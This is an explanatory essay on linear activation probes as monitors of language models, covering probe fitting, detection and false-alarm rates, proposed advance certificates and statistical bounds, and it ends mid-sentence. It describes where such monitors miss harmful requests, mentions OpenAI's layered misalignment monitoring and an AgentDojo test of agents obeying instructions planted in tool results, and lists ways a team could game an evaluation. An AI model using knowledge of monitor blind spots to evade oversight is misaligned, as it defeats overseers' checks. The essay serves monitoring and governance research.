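# Predicting a probe's performance before training, and what advance certificates can do for AI governance

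## What a probe is and when its performance can be predicted

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that engineers train on a large language model's activations to detect some property, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. Activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes text to produce the next word. At each layer, the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) form a vector, typically with several thousand entries. Training the probe does not change the model.

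Probes come from research on image recognition. To understand how networks work, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the activations at many layers of several networks. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe at the input mislabelled 99% of held-out images and the probe on the last block mislabelled 31%, with the error falling at almost every step between. Probes have since become a kind of monitor, a tool that watches a deployed model and raises alarms. Linear probes are attractive for this because they add almost no computation, since the model has already computed the activations. By comparison, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that screening one Anthropic model's traffic with a smaller language model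 adds about 25% to the computation.

OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its most capable systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath an AI reviewer and an investigating agent. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says OpenAI takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Some traffic, including frontier reinforcement-learning runs, bypasses the probes and goes directly to the AI reviewer.

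Safety teams can use the 5% sample to find out what a probe misses once it is running. Finding out earlier is harder. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, observe that teams can't tell in advance from the model or the labels how well a probe will do, so they have to train and compare many configurations. Whether a calculation could replace some of that work depends on how the probe is made, which measure of performance one wants to predict, and what is already available.

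### Fitting a linear probe

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline as a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. To train it, engineers label a set of requests as harmful (1) or harmless (0), run the model on each one, and record the activations at a chosen layer. This gives one vector per token, so they need a rule for reducing each request to a single vector, such as keeping only the last token's vector or averaging all of them. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that averaging did badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average.

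Call the resulting vector x. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, of the same length as x, and a single number b. Its score for a request is

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far along that direction the request's activations lie.

Two methods of finding w are common, and *Geometry-Lite* (2026) uses both. The first takes the difference between the average vector of the harmful requests and that of the harmless ones. The second, logistic regression, passes the score through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until these numbers match the labels as closely as possible. The last step is to set a threshold τ. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a score above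 τ trigger a safeguard in place of the model's ordinary reply. Their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

Training a probe also requires choosing a layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, by cross-validation, fitting probes on part of the training data and comparing them on the rest. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which looks for harmful sequences of actions by AI agents, does this carefully. It rescales each dimension of the activations to a common spread, fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and selects both the layer and the strength of the penalty on validation folds inside the training data. It then refits the chosen probe and scores it on the test data only once. The test data is kept out of the selection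 because, with dozens of layers to try, the best layer's score is partly due to luck, and testing on the data used to choose it would not reveal that.

Prediction is more plausible for linear probes than for neural networks in general because fitting a linear probe by logistic regression is, as Alain and Bengio point out, a convex problem. The fit therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a penalty on the weights, the solution is also unique, so the same activations, labels and settings give the same probe. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found high variance between random starting points, particularly for non-linear probes, and trained many copies to keep a good one. A linear probe fitted this way does not vary with its starting point, so the remaining uncertainty is about the data.

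A large activation vector, however, makes overfitting easier. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can perfectly separate any 4,097 points in general position, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new ones. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit so badly that its measurements are meaningless.

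They also found that the layers of an untrained network gave usable features. On handwritten digit recognition, random layers alone cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A probe that works well is therefore weak evidence that the model "has" a concept in any interesting sense. This hardly matters to a deployer, who needs the alarms to be right, because a claim about the probe's performance doesn't depend on what the model understands.

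### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A hypothetical deployer runs a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations and wants a linear probe to screen incoming requests. The probe must flag at least 80% of harmful requests (its detection rate, or true positive rate) and at most 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate).

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how much of the traffic is harmful and what each alarm triggers. Suppose the model receives a million requests a day and a thousand of them are harmful. A probe that exactly meets both requirements catches 800, misses 200, and raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in thirteen points to a harmful request. That would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user, but acceptable if an alarm only sent the request to a slower and better classifier. Anthropic uses a probe in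 this second way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system with a linear probe as its first stage. Running in the background on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of it, though the probe itself can flag far more.

Both rates depend on the threshold τ. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also raises more false alarms. A threshold and the two rates it produces are called an operating point. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Wu and Wei call 1 − AUROC the probe error.

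The table below shows how a hypothetical probe with an AUROC of 0.95 performs at four thresholds. The calculations assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless requests | Misses per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 100 | 780 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5% | 75% | 5,000 | 250 |
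| 10% | 85% | 10,000 | 150 |

With an AUROC of 0.95, this probe misses half of what it should find at the deployer's false-alarm rate of 1%, although that AUROC looks excellent in a results table. On the same assumption, detecting 80% at that rate requires an AUROC of about 0.987, or a probe error of 0.013.

Real probes show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, meaning ones that could lead to significant harm. Their best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor they tested caught 55%. The change of data may explain some of the drop, but the table suggests the figure would not be far above 43% even without that change.

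Cunningham, Peng and colleagues judged the AUROC unreliable at low false-alarm rates, and the detection rate at any single false-alarm rate too noisy, so they averaged detection rates over logarithmically spaced false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. That seems a sensible way to rank designs, but the hypothetical deployer is still responsible for performance at one threshold. Even an accurate prediction of the AUROC gives the performance at that threshold only if the deployer assumes a shape for the score distributions.

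### Three meanings of "before training"

Both the probe and the model are trained, and the model may be trained more than once, so a promise about performance "before training" can refer to quite different situations.

In the easiest situation, the model is finished and only the probe is missing. The deployer can run any request through the model and read its activations, and knows the architecture, the candidate layers and the fitting procedure, but has few labels. With a few hundred labels, the deployer can estimate where the harmful and harmless activations lie and how widely each group scatters, then calculate how well a linear boundary should separate them. Alternatively, the deployer can fit probes on 50, 100 and 200 examples and extrapolate from how performance changes with the number of examples. These predictions are useful when most of the labels have yet to be bought. Anyone who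 already has all the labels should simply fit the probe and measure its performance, since fitting a linear probe takes little computation. Long inputs are an exception: Kramár and colleagues found that including them in training increased the computation required more than tenfold.

In a second situation, a working probe is in place and the deployer is about to train the model further, perhaps on its own customer records. Further training can degrade a probe that worked well before. The deployer knows the old activations, the weights w, the measured detection rate, and the training plan (which data, how many steps, how large a change to the model), but not the new activations. If training moves the vector of some request from x to x + δ, the score from a frozen probe, one that stays unchanged while the model under it changes, differs by w·δ. Only the part of δ along w changes the score,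 and it can push harmful requests under the threshold. The deployer can calculate how much movement the probe would tolerate, but then needs a reason to believe that the planned training will stay within that amount, either from a limit on the size of the update or from experience with similar ones. If the deployer plans to refit the probe afterwards, the old labels on requests remain valid, and the task becomes the easier one of predicting a new probe's performance on a finished model, though it has to wait until the update is done.

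Prediction is hardest for a model that does not exist yet. Its developer knows the intended size, architecture and training plan, and may already have labelled requests, because the harmfulness of a request does not depend on which model receives it. The developer cannot yet label the model's own answers or measure the geometry of its activations, and so can only extrapolate from other models. Wu and Wei tested this by fitting curves to the smaller members of a model family, recording a prediction for the next size up, and then training probes on that larger model. The predicted probe error came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in each fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

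This result is good enough for planning but poor for the hypothetical deployer, who can tolerate a probe error of at most 0.013. If the predicted error is 0.013 but the actual error is 0.033, then under the bell-curve assumption the probe catches about 61% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, well short of 80%. The test also used only models that already existed, and each prediction stayed within one model family. A developer who changes the training recipe between model sizes has less reason to trust such predictions.

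### What a prediction is for

Wu and Wei start from the problem that a team must pay for labels to train a new probe for every new model, and cannot tell beforehand how many labels will be enough. The amount of training data in published work varies widely. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. McKenzie and colleagues, who also began with synthetic data, got a visible improvement from adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used. A deployer would like to know whether more labels will help enough before paying for them. If the activations of the two classes overlap heavily at the chosen layer, even the best possible probe will perform too poorly. Another 50,000 labels will only bring the trained probe closer to that limit, and the money should go towards a different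 layer or a different model.

The other planning use is choosing between models. A deployer can ask which of two models will be easier to monitor, and might accept a slightly weaker one to get a much better probe. The deployer has to choose early, because switching models after building a product on one is expensive.

Prediction matters most for oversight because it helps a team set a sensible standard before seeing its results. A team that sees the results first can reach a pass in many ways without lying. It can move the threshold, report the AUROC when the detection rate disappoints, switch to a layer that did well on the test data, or decide that a difficult group of requests was unrepresentative. If the invented deployer writes down 80% and 1% beforehand, along with the population of requests to which they apply, it rules out most of these options. A prediction helps it choose figures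 that are neither trivial nor impossible to meet. Outsiders can also check the prediction against the result. If a probe was predicted to catch 85% but catches 62%, one of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong, and the deployer has a reason to find out which before relying on the probe.

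## Writing the claim and choosing a kind of guarantee

An advance certificate is a checkable statement about a monitor's performance, made before the training it concerns, with its assumptions and a level of confidence. The deployer's two figures, 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, are not yet an advance certificate. To check them, an outsider would need to know which model, requests and definition of harm the deployer meant.

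### The terms of the claim

A weak version of the claim might read: "A linear probe on our model will detect harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.95." This version is almost impossible to refute because the deployer can still change its terms after seeing the results. The table below gives a strong version, with invented details.

| Item | Strong version | What the weak version leaves open |
|---|---|---|
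| Model version | Release 3.2, identified by a checksum of its weights | Whether the claim covers later releases |
| Layer | Layer 20, last token of the request | Picking the best layer afterwards |
| Property | "Harmful" as defined in version 4 of the usage policy | Redefining the difficult cases as harmless |
| Data distribution | English requests through the public interface, September 2026 | Testing on an easy benchmark |
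| Probe family | Logistic regression with a stated penalty on the weights | Switching to a larger classifier |
| Sample size | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless labelled requests | Adding labels until the probe passes |
| Operating point | At least 80% detection and at most 1% false alarms, per request, at a threshold set by a stated rule | Reporting whichever measure looks best |
| Confidence level | 95% for both rates together | How much luck could explain a pass |
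| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the weights, system prompt or policy | Relying on the claim indefinitely |

A deployer who doesn't want to commit to layer 20 can commit to a rule for choosing the layer, such as cross-validation on the training data.

The required sample is hard to collect when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, reviewers would have to read about five million requests to find 5,000 harmful ones. A deployer who uses synthetic examples instead can certify performance only on similar requests, unless it assumes that real harmful requests resemble the synthetic ones. The certificate should state that assumption so that outsiders can challenge it.

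*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes a similar list for probes that monitor AI agents, with eight fields, including the moment at which the monitor reads the activations, the rival monitor used for comparison and the unit on which alarms count. If any field changes, the old evidence then applies only under a further assumption. The unit is easy to overlook, but leaving it out can misstate the false-alarm rate by almost a factor of ten. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, and each conversation contains ten requests. If the alarms are independent, 9.6% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one.

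Gao's experiments also show why the strong version specifies an operating point instead of an AUROC. In one experiment, on the AgentDojo benchmark, probes had to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. Gao labels this test as having insufficient support because it had fewer than the preset minimum of 40 positive cases, but catching none of 38 is hard to attribute to a small sample.

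Gao sorts claims about probes into three levels. The lowest is that the activations contain usable information about the property, which a good held-out AUROC can establish. The middle level is that the probe adds something to a competing monitor that reads only the visible text. The highest is that the probe's alarms are reliable at a fixed threshold. The weak version belongs on the lowest level and the strong version on the highest, which none of Gao's four test settings reached.

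The data distribution matters because good performance on one distribution does not limit the errors on another. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this by adding to a classifier a large weight on an input coordinate that is zero throughout the certification data. The original and altered classifiers give identical outputs on that data, so no measurement of accuracy or calibration there can distinguish them. If the coordinate becomes non-zero in use, the altered classifier can fail badly.

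A penalised linear probe would not acquire such a weight on its own, because the penalty pushes the weight to zero on any direction that never varies in training. It seems more likely that the probe would give too little weight to a direction that matters. Suppose harmful requests in Portuguese differ from harmless ones mainly along a direction that hardly varies in English text. A probe trained on English would give that direction little weight and so miss the harmful Portuguese requests. The strong version therefore covers only English.

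The 95% refers to the randomness of sampling. If many deployers drew fresh samples and issued certificates by the same valid procedure, at least 95% of the certificates would be true. The 95% is not the chance that the assumptions hold. The strong version makes two claims, and their chances of failure can add up, so the deployer needs 97.5% confidence in each rate to have 95% confidence in both.

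Gao's contract has no expiry date, and Gao treats how a monitor ages after model updates as a separate problem. A deployer still needs an expiry date, because users change their behaviour even when the model stays the same, and without a date nobody has to decide when the evidence is too old.

### What each kind of guarantee assumes

The deployer also needs grounds for believing the strong version of the claim. The available grounds differ in what they assume and how much they establish.

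| Kind of guarantee | What one must assume | What one can conclude | When the number is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound over all distributions | Independent draws from one distribution, of any shape | The true error is at most the training error plus a known term, with stated confidence | After fitting |
| Bound under a distributional assumption | Also a shape for the data, such as two bell-shaped clouds | A limit on the error, with stated confidence | Before fitting, given the parameters of the shape |
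| Asymptotic prediction | A shape, and a sample and dimension large enough for a limiting formula | An expected value, without a proven margin of error | Before fitting |
| Forecast | The new case resembles past cases | A likely value, with a record of past misses | Before fitting |
| Upper limit on any probe | A shape and a measured separation | No probe can do better, though a given probe may do much worse | Before fitting |
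| Bound from a held-out test | Independent draws, and a probe that stays fixed during the test | A limit on the true error, with stated confidence | After fitting |

An asymptotic formula can be very accurate and still mislead at a particular sample size. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives an example. Many researchers put an interval of two standard deviations around a measured error rate, which is justified when the number of test cases is very large. But if a classifier makes no errors on a hundred test cases, the interval has zero width, which implies that the classifier will never be wrong.

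A forecast is supported by a track record, not a proof. Wu and Wei's predictions for larger models are forecasts, and their method sets no limit on how wrong the next one could be.

Forecasts can still help a team choose which probes to test. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) studies when one AI agent can skip another's message and still give the same answer. In the first 22 settings, skipping passed a statistical test only where a preliminary AUROC was at least 0.82. A draft recorded this pattern before the results came in for five more settings, all of which had AUROCs below 0.79 and failed the test. The guarantee on how often skipping would change the answer still came only from the test.

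An upper limit on a probe's performance can only rule a claim out. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves such a limit for two classes of activations that form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. Let the separation D be the distance between the class means, in units of the spread within each class. No classifier, linear or not, can have an AUROC above Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the deployer measured a separation of 2, the limit would be 0.92, and the best possible probe would catch 37% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The deployer could then drop the claim without training anything.

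Gao derives a different upper limit that needs no assumption about shape. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about harm that the text lacks. An ideal classifier reading the full text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text classifiers are far from ideal, so a probe can still beat them in practice.

### Assuming nothing about the shape of the data

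A regulator might prefer the bound over all distributions, because the deployer then has no assumption about the activations to get wrong. To see what it costs, start with a probe whose weights are already fixed. If it makes a certain share of errors on n independent test cases, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is 0.12 for 100 cases, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. *Some Statistical Learning Theory* calculates these values and warns that they don't apply to a classifier chosen using the same data, because one of many candidates may do well on the sample by chance.

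When there are finitely many candidates, the correction is small. Suppose the deployer trains 160 probes, one for each combination of 32 layers and 5 penalties, and picks the best one on the 10,000 test cases. Each probe gets a 160th of the permitted chance of failure, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(160/δ) and the added term rises from 0.012 to 0.020. Langford calls the general version of this argument the Occam's Razor bound.

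Fitting a linear probe, however, means choosing among infinitely many weight vectors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that we can instead count the distinct labellings these vectors produce on the sample, so two probes that label every sample point the same way count as one.

For linear boundaries, Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the derivation, which adds one point at a time. Let C(d, p) be the number of ways in which boundaries through the origin can label p points in d dimensions. Now add another point. If a boundary that produces some labelling can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the point either label, so the old labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so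 C(d − 1, p) of the old labellings split. Hence

C(d, p + 1) = C(d, p) + C(d − 1, p).

The solution is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to d − 1. A probe's constant b acts as one more dimension, so the deployer's probe has d = 4,097.

A linear boundary can reproduce all 2ᵖ possible labellings of p training requests when p is at most 4,097, so a perfect training score is uninformative at that size. At 8,194 requests, it can reproduce exactly half of all labellings. At 10,000, the share is below one in 10⁷⁰, so a perfect score shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not how well the probe will do on new requests.

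These counts assume points in general position, meaning without special alignments. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that such alignments reduce the number of possible labellings and make the exact number harder to find.

Vapnik's bound turns the number of labellings into a limit on the error. It uses the VC dimension h, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, proves that this is d + 1 for linear boundaries in d dimensions, which gives h = 4,097 for the deployer. With confidence 1 − δ,

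true error ≤ training error + √( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

The term containing h is the logarithm of an upper limit on the number of labellings of 2n points. There are 2n points because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. The table applies both formulas to the deployer's probe at 95% confidence.

| Labelled examples n | Added term, trained on all n (Vapnik) | Added term, tested on n fresh cases (Hoeffding) |
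|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |

Burges points out that with 10,000 examples, the term Vapnik's bound adds to the training error exceeds 1 once h/n is above 0.37. The deployer's h/n is 0.41, so the bound is above 1 and doesn't rule out any possible error rate.

The choice of textbook makes little difference. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) gives the same formula, also with h = d + 1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version with different constants, which comes to 1.26 at 10,000 examples and 0.23 at a million. The formula requires independent draws from a single distribution, a finite h, and a sample of at least h/2 for the logarithm to be valid. The deployer's numbers meet the last two conditions.

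Even a million examples would not support the strong version. With no training errors, the bound would still allow a true error of 0.17. If half of the cases are harmful, those errors could all be misses, and the probe would then detect only 66% of harmful requests. Reducing the added term to 0.01 would take about 550 million examples. Sharper bounds exist for probes that make no training errors, but they still require more than ten million.

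Vapnik's formula requires a lot of data even in low dimensions. An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is to find how many examples keep the gap between training and true error below 0.01, with 99% confidence, for a linear classifier in ten dimensions. By the formula, the answer is about 1.5 million. Because the formula's added term is a square root, making it ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as much data.

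None of this is evidence that the probe is bad. Burges gives the example of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. The bound does not apply to this classifier because its VC dimension is infinite, yet the classifier often works well. Vapnik's bound is loose for the deployer because it has to hold for every distribution, including ones in which the activations are unrelated to harm.

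A better proof would not remove the problem. Hai and Li show that every fitting method has some distribution on which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. In their hard case, the two clouds overlap heavily, with a separation of at most 1. Nobody would want to deploy a probe on such activations, but a bound that holds for all distributions must cover them.

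The held-out test does much better because the deployer has already chosen the probe, so only one candidate needs to be evaluated. Langford describes it as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test cases, and a verifier then checks it. However, the test uses labels that could have gone into training, and it comes too late to help decide whether to train.

Hoeffding's formula is also too loose for a small false-alarm rate. Its margin of 0.012 exceeds the deployer's allowance of 0.01, so even a test with no false alarms among 10,000 harmless requests would fail to establish the claim. The exact binomial calculation that Langford recommends gives much tighter bounds at low rates. With it, 83 or fewer false alarms in 10,000 show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

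Cross-validation scores can't simply replace this test. Gorriz (2026) explains in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that the folds' training sets overlap, so the fold results are not independent, and using more folds doesn't necessarily produce more evidence.

### Bounds that use the fitted probe

Some bounds fall between the held-out test and Vapnik's bound. They use all the labels for training but also take account of how the fitting turned out. Margin bounds, for example, use the margin γ. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines the margin of a boundary that separates the training data as its distance to the nearest training point. Requiring a wide margin excludes most of the boundaries that could fit random labels. If all activations lie within a ball of radius R, then R²/γ² replaces the dimension in the bound. The bound therefore no longer depends on the dimension of 4,096, as *Patterns,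 predictions, and actions* (2021) emphasises.

Hai and Li give a version with explicit constants. In terms of R and γ, the true error is at most the training error plus

2(R/γ)/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where the training error now also includes a partial penalty for points that are on the correct side but inside the margin. With 10,000 examples and a margin one tenth of the radius, the added terms come to 0.24 at 95% confidence, compared with 1.03 from Vapnik's bound. With a margin one fifth of the radius they come to 0.14, and with one fiftieth the bound is empty again.

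Before fitting, the deployer can fix R by rescaling every activation vector to length 1, and it can choose the γ that goes into the formula. It cannot know beforehand how many training requests will end up inside the margin or on the wrong side. A large γ makes the added terms small but may put so many requests inside the margin that the total gets worse. If the deployer picks γ after seeing the data, it must add a further correction for that choice, as it did when choosing among 160 probes.

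PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") reward a good guess about the weights. Before seeing the training labels, the deployer writes down a probability distribution P over possible weight vectors. After fitting, it describes the result by another distribution, Q, typically a small cloud around the fitted weights. Langford's version of the bound is, with confidence 1 − δ,

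KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. On the left it compares two error rates, and the bound limits how far the true error can exceed the training error. On the right it measures how far the fitted probe is from the guess. Suppose the deployer has 10,000 examples and a training error of 2%. The true error is then at most 6.3% if the divergence between Q and P is 200, and at most 24% if it is 2,000. Strictly, the bound covers a probe that draws its weights at random from Q for each request, but Langford notes that such a probe can be made to almost always agree with the fixed one.

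If P and Q are bell curves with the same spread σ in every direction, KL(Q ‖ P) is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A deployer with an older set of labels can fit a probe to them and centre P on that probe's weights. If the new probe's weights are close to the old one's, the bound will be tight. The deployer fixes P, n and δ before fitting the new probe, but learns Q and the training error only afterwards.

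All the bounds computed from training data add a term to the training error. Before fitting the probe, the deployer may know the size of that term but not the training error. Langford states that assuming independent draws is not enough to determine whether learning will succeed on a given problem, and that extra assumptions are needed. If the model is already trained and only the probe remains to be fitted, the deployer can base such assumptions on activations it has already measured.

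## Predicting a probe from the geometry of the activations

The deployer can predict how well a linear probe should perform on a finished model, and how many labels the probe will need, by measuring the model's activations on some labelled requests and assuming a shape for the two classes of activations.

### Two bell-shaped clouds

Suppose that harmful activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ₁ and harmless ones another with mean μ₀. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. In this notation, the separation D is given by

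D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

According to *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* (2014), a brain-imaging methods paper, D completely characterises how well one can tell two such classes apart.

The best linear probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹δ. Its score is a weighted sum of normal variables, so the scores in each class also follow a bell curve. After shifting and rescaling, harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean D and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean D and variance 2. It is positive with probability

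AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

which is the limit that Hai and Li prove for all classifiers. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.326, because 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that value. Hence

detection rate = Φ(D − 2.326).

The hypothetical deployer wants a detection rate of at least 80%, which requires D − 2.326 to be at least 0.842. The separation D must therefore be at least about 3.17, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.987 calculated earlier. Near this separation, an error of 0.1 in D changes the predicted detection rate by about three percentage points.

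*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides data for checking the bell-curve assumption. The study fitted probes for harmful requests on 12 small open models, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and reported both the AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table converts each measured AUROC into a separation, then calculates the detection rate that the formula implies.

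| Detector | Measured AUROC | Detection implied by the formula | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Probe based on angles | 0.962 | 57% | 61% |
| Safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 45% | 30% |

The figures for the three probes are averages over the 12 models. The formula somewhat underestimates their performance and greatly overestimates the safety classifier's, so a deployer can't correct the error by adjusting every prediction in the same direction. An error of five points is tolerable for planning, but it is too large for a certificate if the predicted detection rate is 82% and the requirement is 80%.

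The measured separation also depends on which prompts the deployer compares. Llorente-Saguer took the harmful prompts for fitting from AdvBench, where they all end in a full stop, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, where most do not. Punctuation alone would have separated the two sources almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it. A deployer that missed this difference would have measured a high D without learning anything about harm.

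### How many labels the probe needs

The separation D describes the best possible probe, but the deployer only has a probe fitted to n labelled requests, half of them harmful. Suppose this is a difference-of-means probe and, for now, that the deployer knows Σ exactly. The deployer can then rescale the activations so that each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and δ has length D.

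Each class mean is averaged over n/2 requests, so its random error has variance 2/n in each of the d directions. The difference between the two means has an error of variance 4/n per direction. The fitted weights are therefore w = δ + e, where e is noise with a squared length of about 4d/n.

In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given one. The noise e therefore makes w longer but hardly changes its overlap with δ. The mean scores of the two classes differ by w·δ ≈ D², while the standard deviation of the scores within each class is the length of w, about √(D² + 4d/n). The fitted probe's separation is the ratio of these numbers:

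Dₙ = D²/√(D² + 4d/n).

The next table applies this to the hypothetical deployer, with d = 4,096 and an assumed true separation of 3.5.

| Labelled requests n | Separation of the fitted probe | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.26 | 0.814 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.947 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 2.71 | 0.972 | 65% |
| 6,100 | 3.17 | 0.987 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 3.29 | 0.990 | 83% |
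| No limit | 3.50 | 0.993 | 88% |

The approximations in the derivation introduce little error here. With 1,000 labels, chance differences between samples change the true detection rate by about one percentage point. The calculation assumes that the deployer can set the threshold accurately, which is realistic because harmless requests are plentiful. Because it also assumes a shape for the data, it needs far fewer examples than Vapnik's distribution-free bound, which needed hundreds of millions to give a comparable result.

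The number of labels needed to reach 80% detection rises steeply as the true separation, D, falls. The deployer needs about 1,700 labels if D is 4, about 6,100 if it is 3.5, and about 79,000 if it is 3.2. If D is below 3.17, no number of labels is enough.

Assuming that Σ is known exactly is optimistic, because a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million distinct entries. If the deployer estimates Σ from the same n labelled requests, as Fisher's linear discriminant does, random-matrix theory predicts that the separation is multiplied by a further factor of √(1 − d/n). Detection with 10,000 labels then falls from 83% to 58%, and reaching 80% requires about 29,000 labels.

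Unlabelled requests can supply most of this information. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, note that for data without heavy tails, about d/ε² unlabelled examples determine a covariance matrix with relative error ε. For an error of 10%, that is roughly 400,000 requests, which a deployer with a million requests a day would receive in less than half a day. Nearly all of these requests would be harmless, so the deployer would have to assume that harmful activations have the same covariance.

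### Unequal directions and few-shot learning

Without any rescaling, a difference-of-means probe is at the mercy of the directions in which activations vary most. The derivation works as before. Let v be the variance of the activations along δ. With unlimited data, the unscaled probe has the separation D∞ = |δ|/√v, which is at most D. With n labels it has

D∞²/√(D∞² + 4k/n), where k = trace(Σ²)/v².

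The number k replaces the dimension d. If all the variation is spread evenly over 35 directions, one of which is δ, then k is 35, and a probe with D∞ = 3.5 would lose less than one percentage point of detection at 1,000 labels. But k can be much larger than d. For example, the activations might have the same standard deviation in 4,095 directions, including δ, and ten times that in one direction unrelated to harm. That one direction adds 10,000 to k and raises the number of labels needed for 80% detection from about 6,100 to about 21,000.

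Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a general theory of this kind to explain how brains learn new concepts from a handful of examples. Their classifier averages the activations of m training examples from each of two concepts, a and b, into prototypes, and assigns a new example to the nearer prototype. For test examples of concept a, the theory predicts an error rate of 1 − Φ(SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

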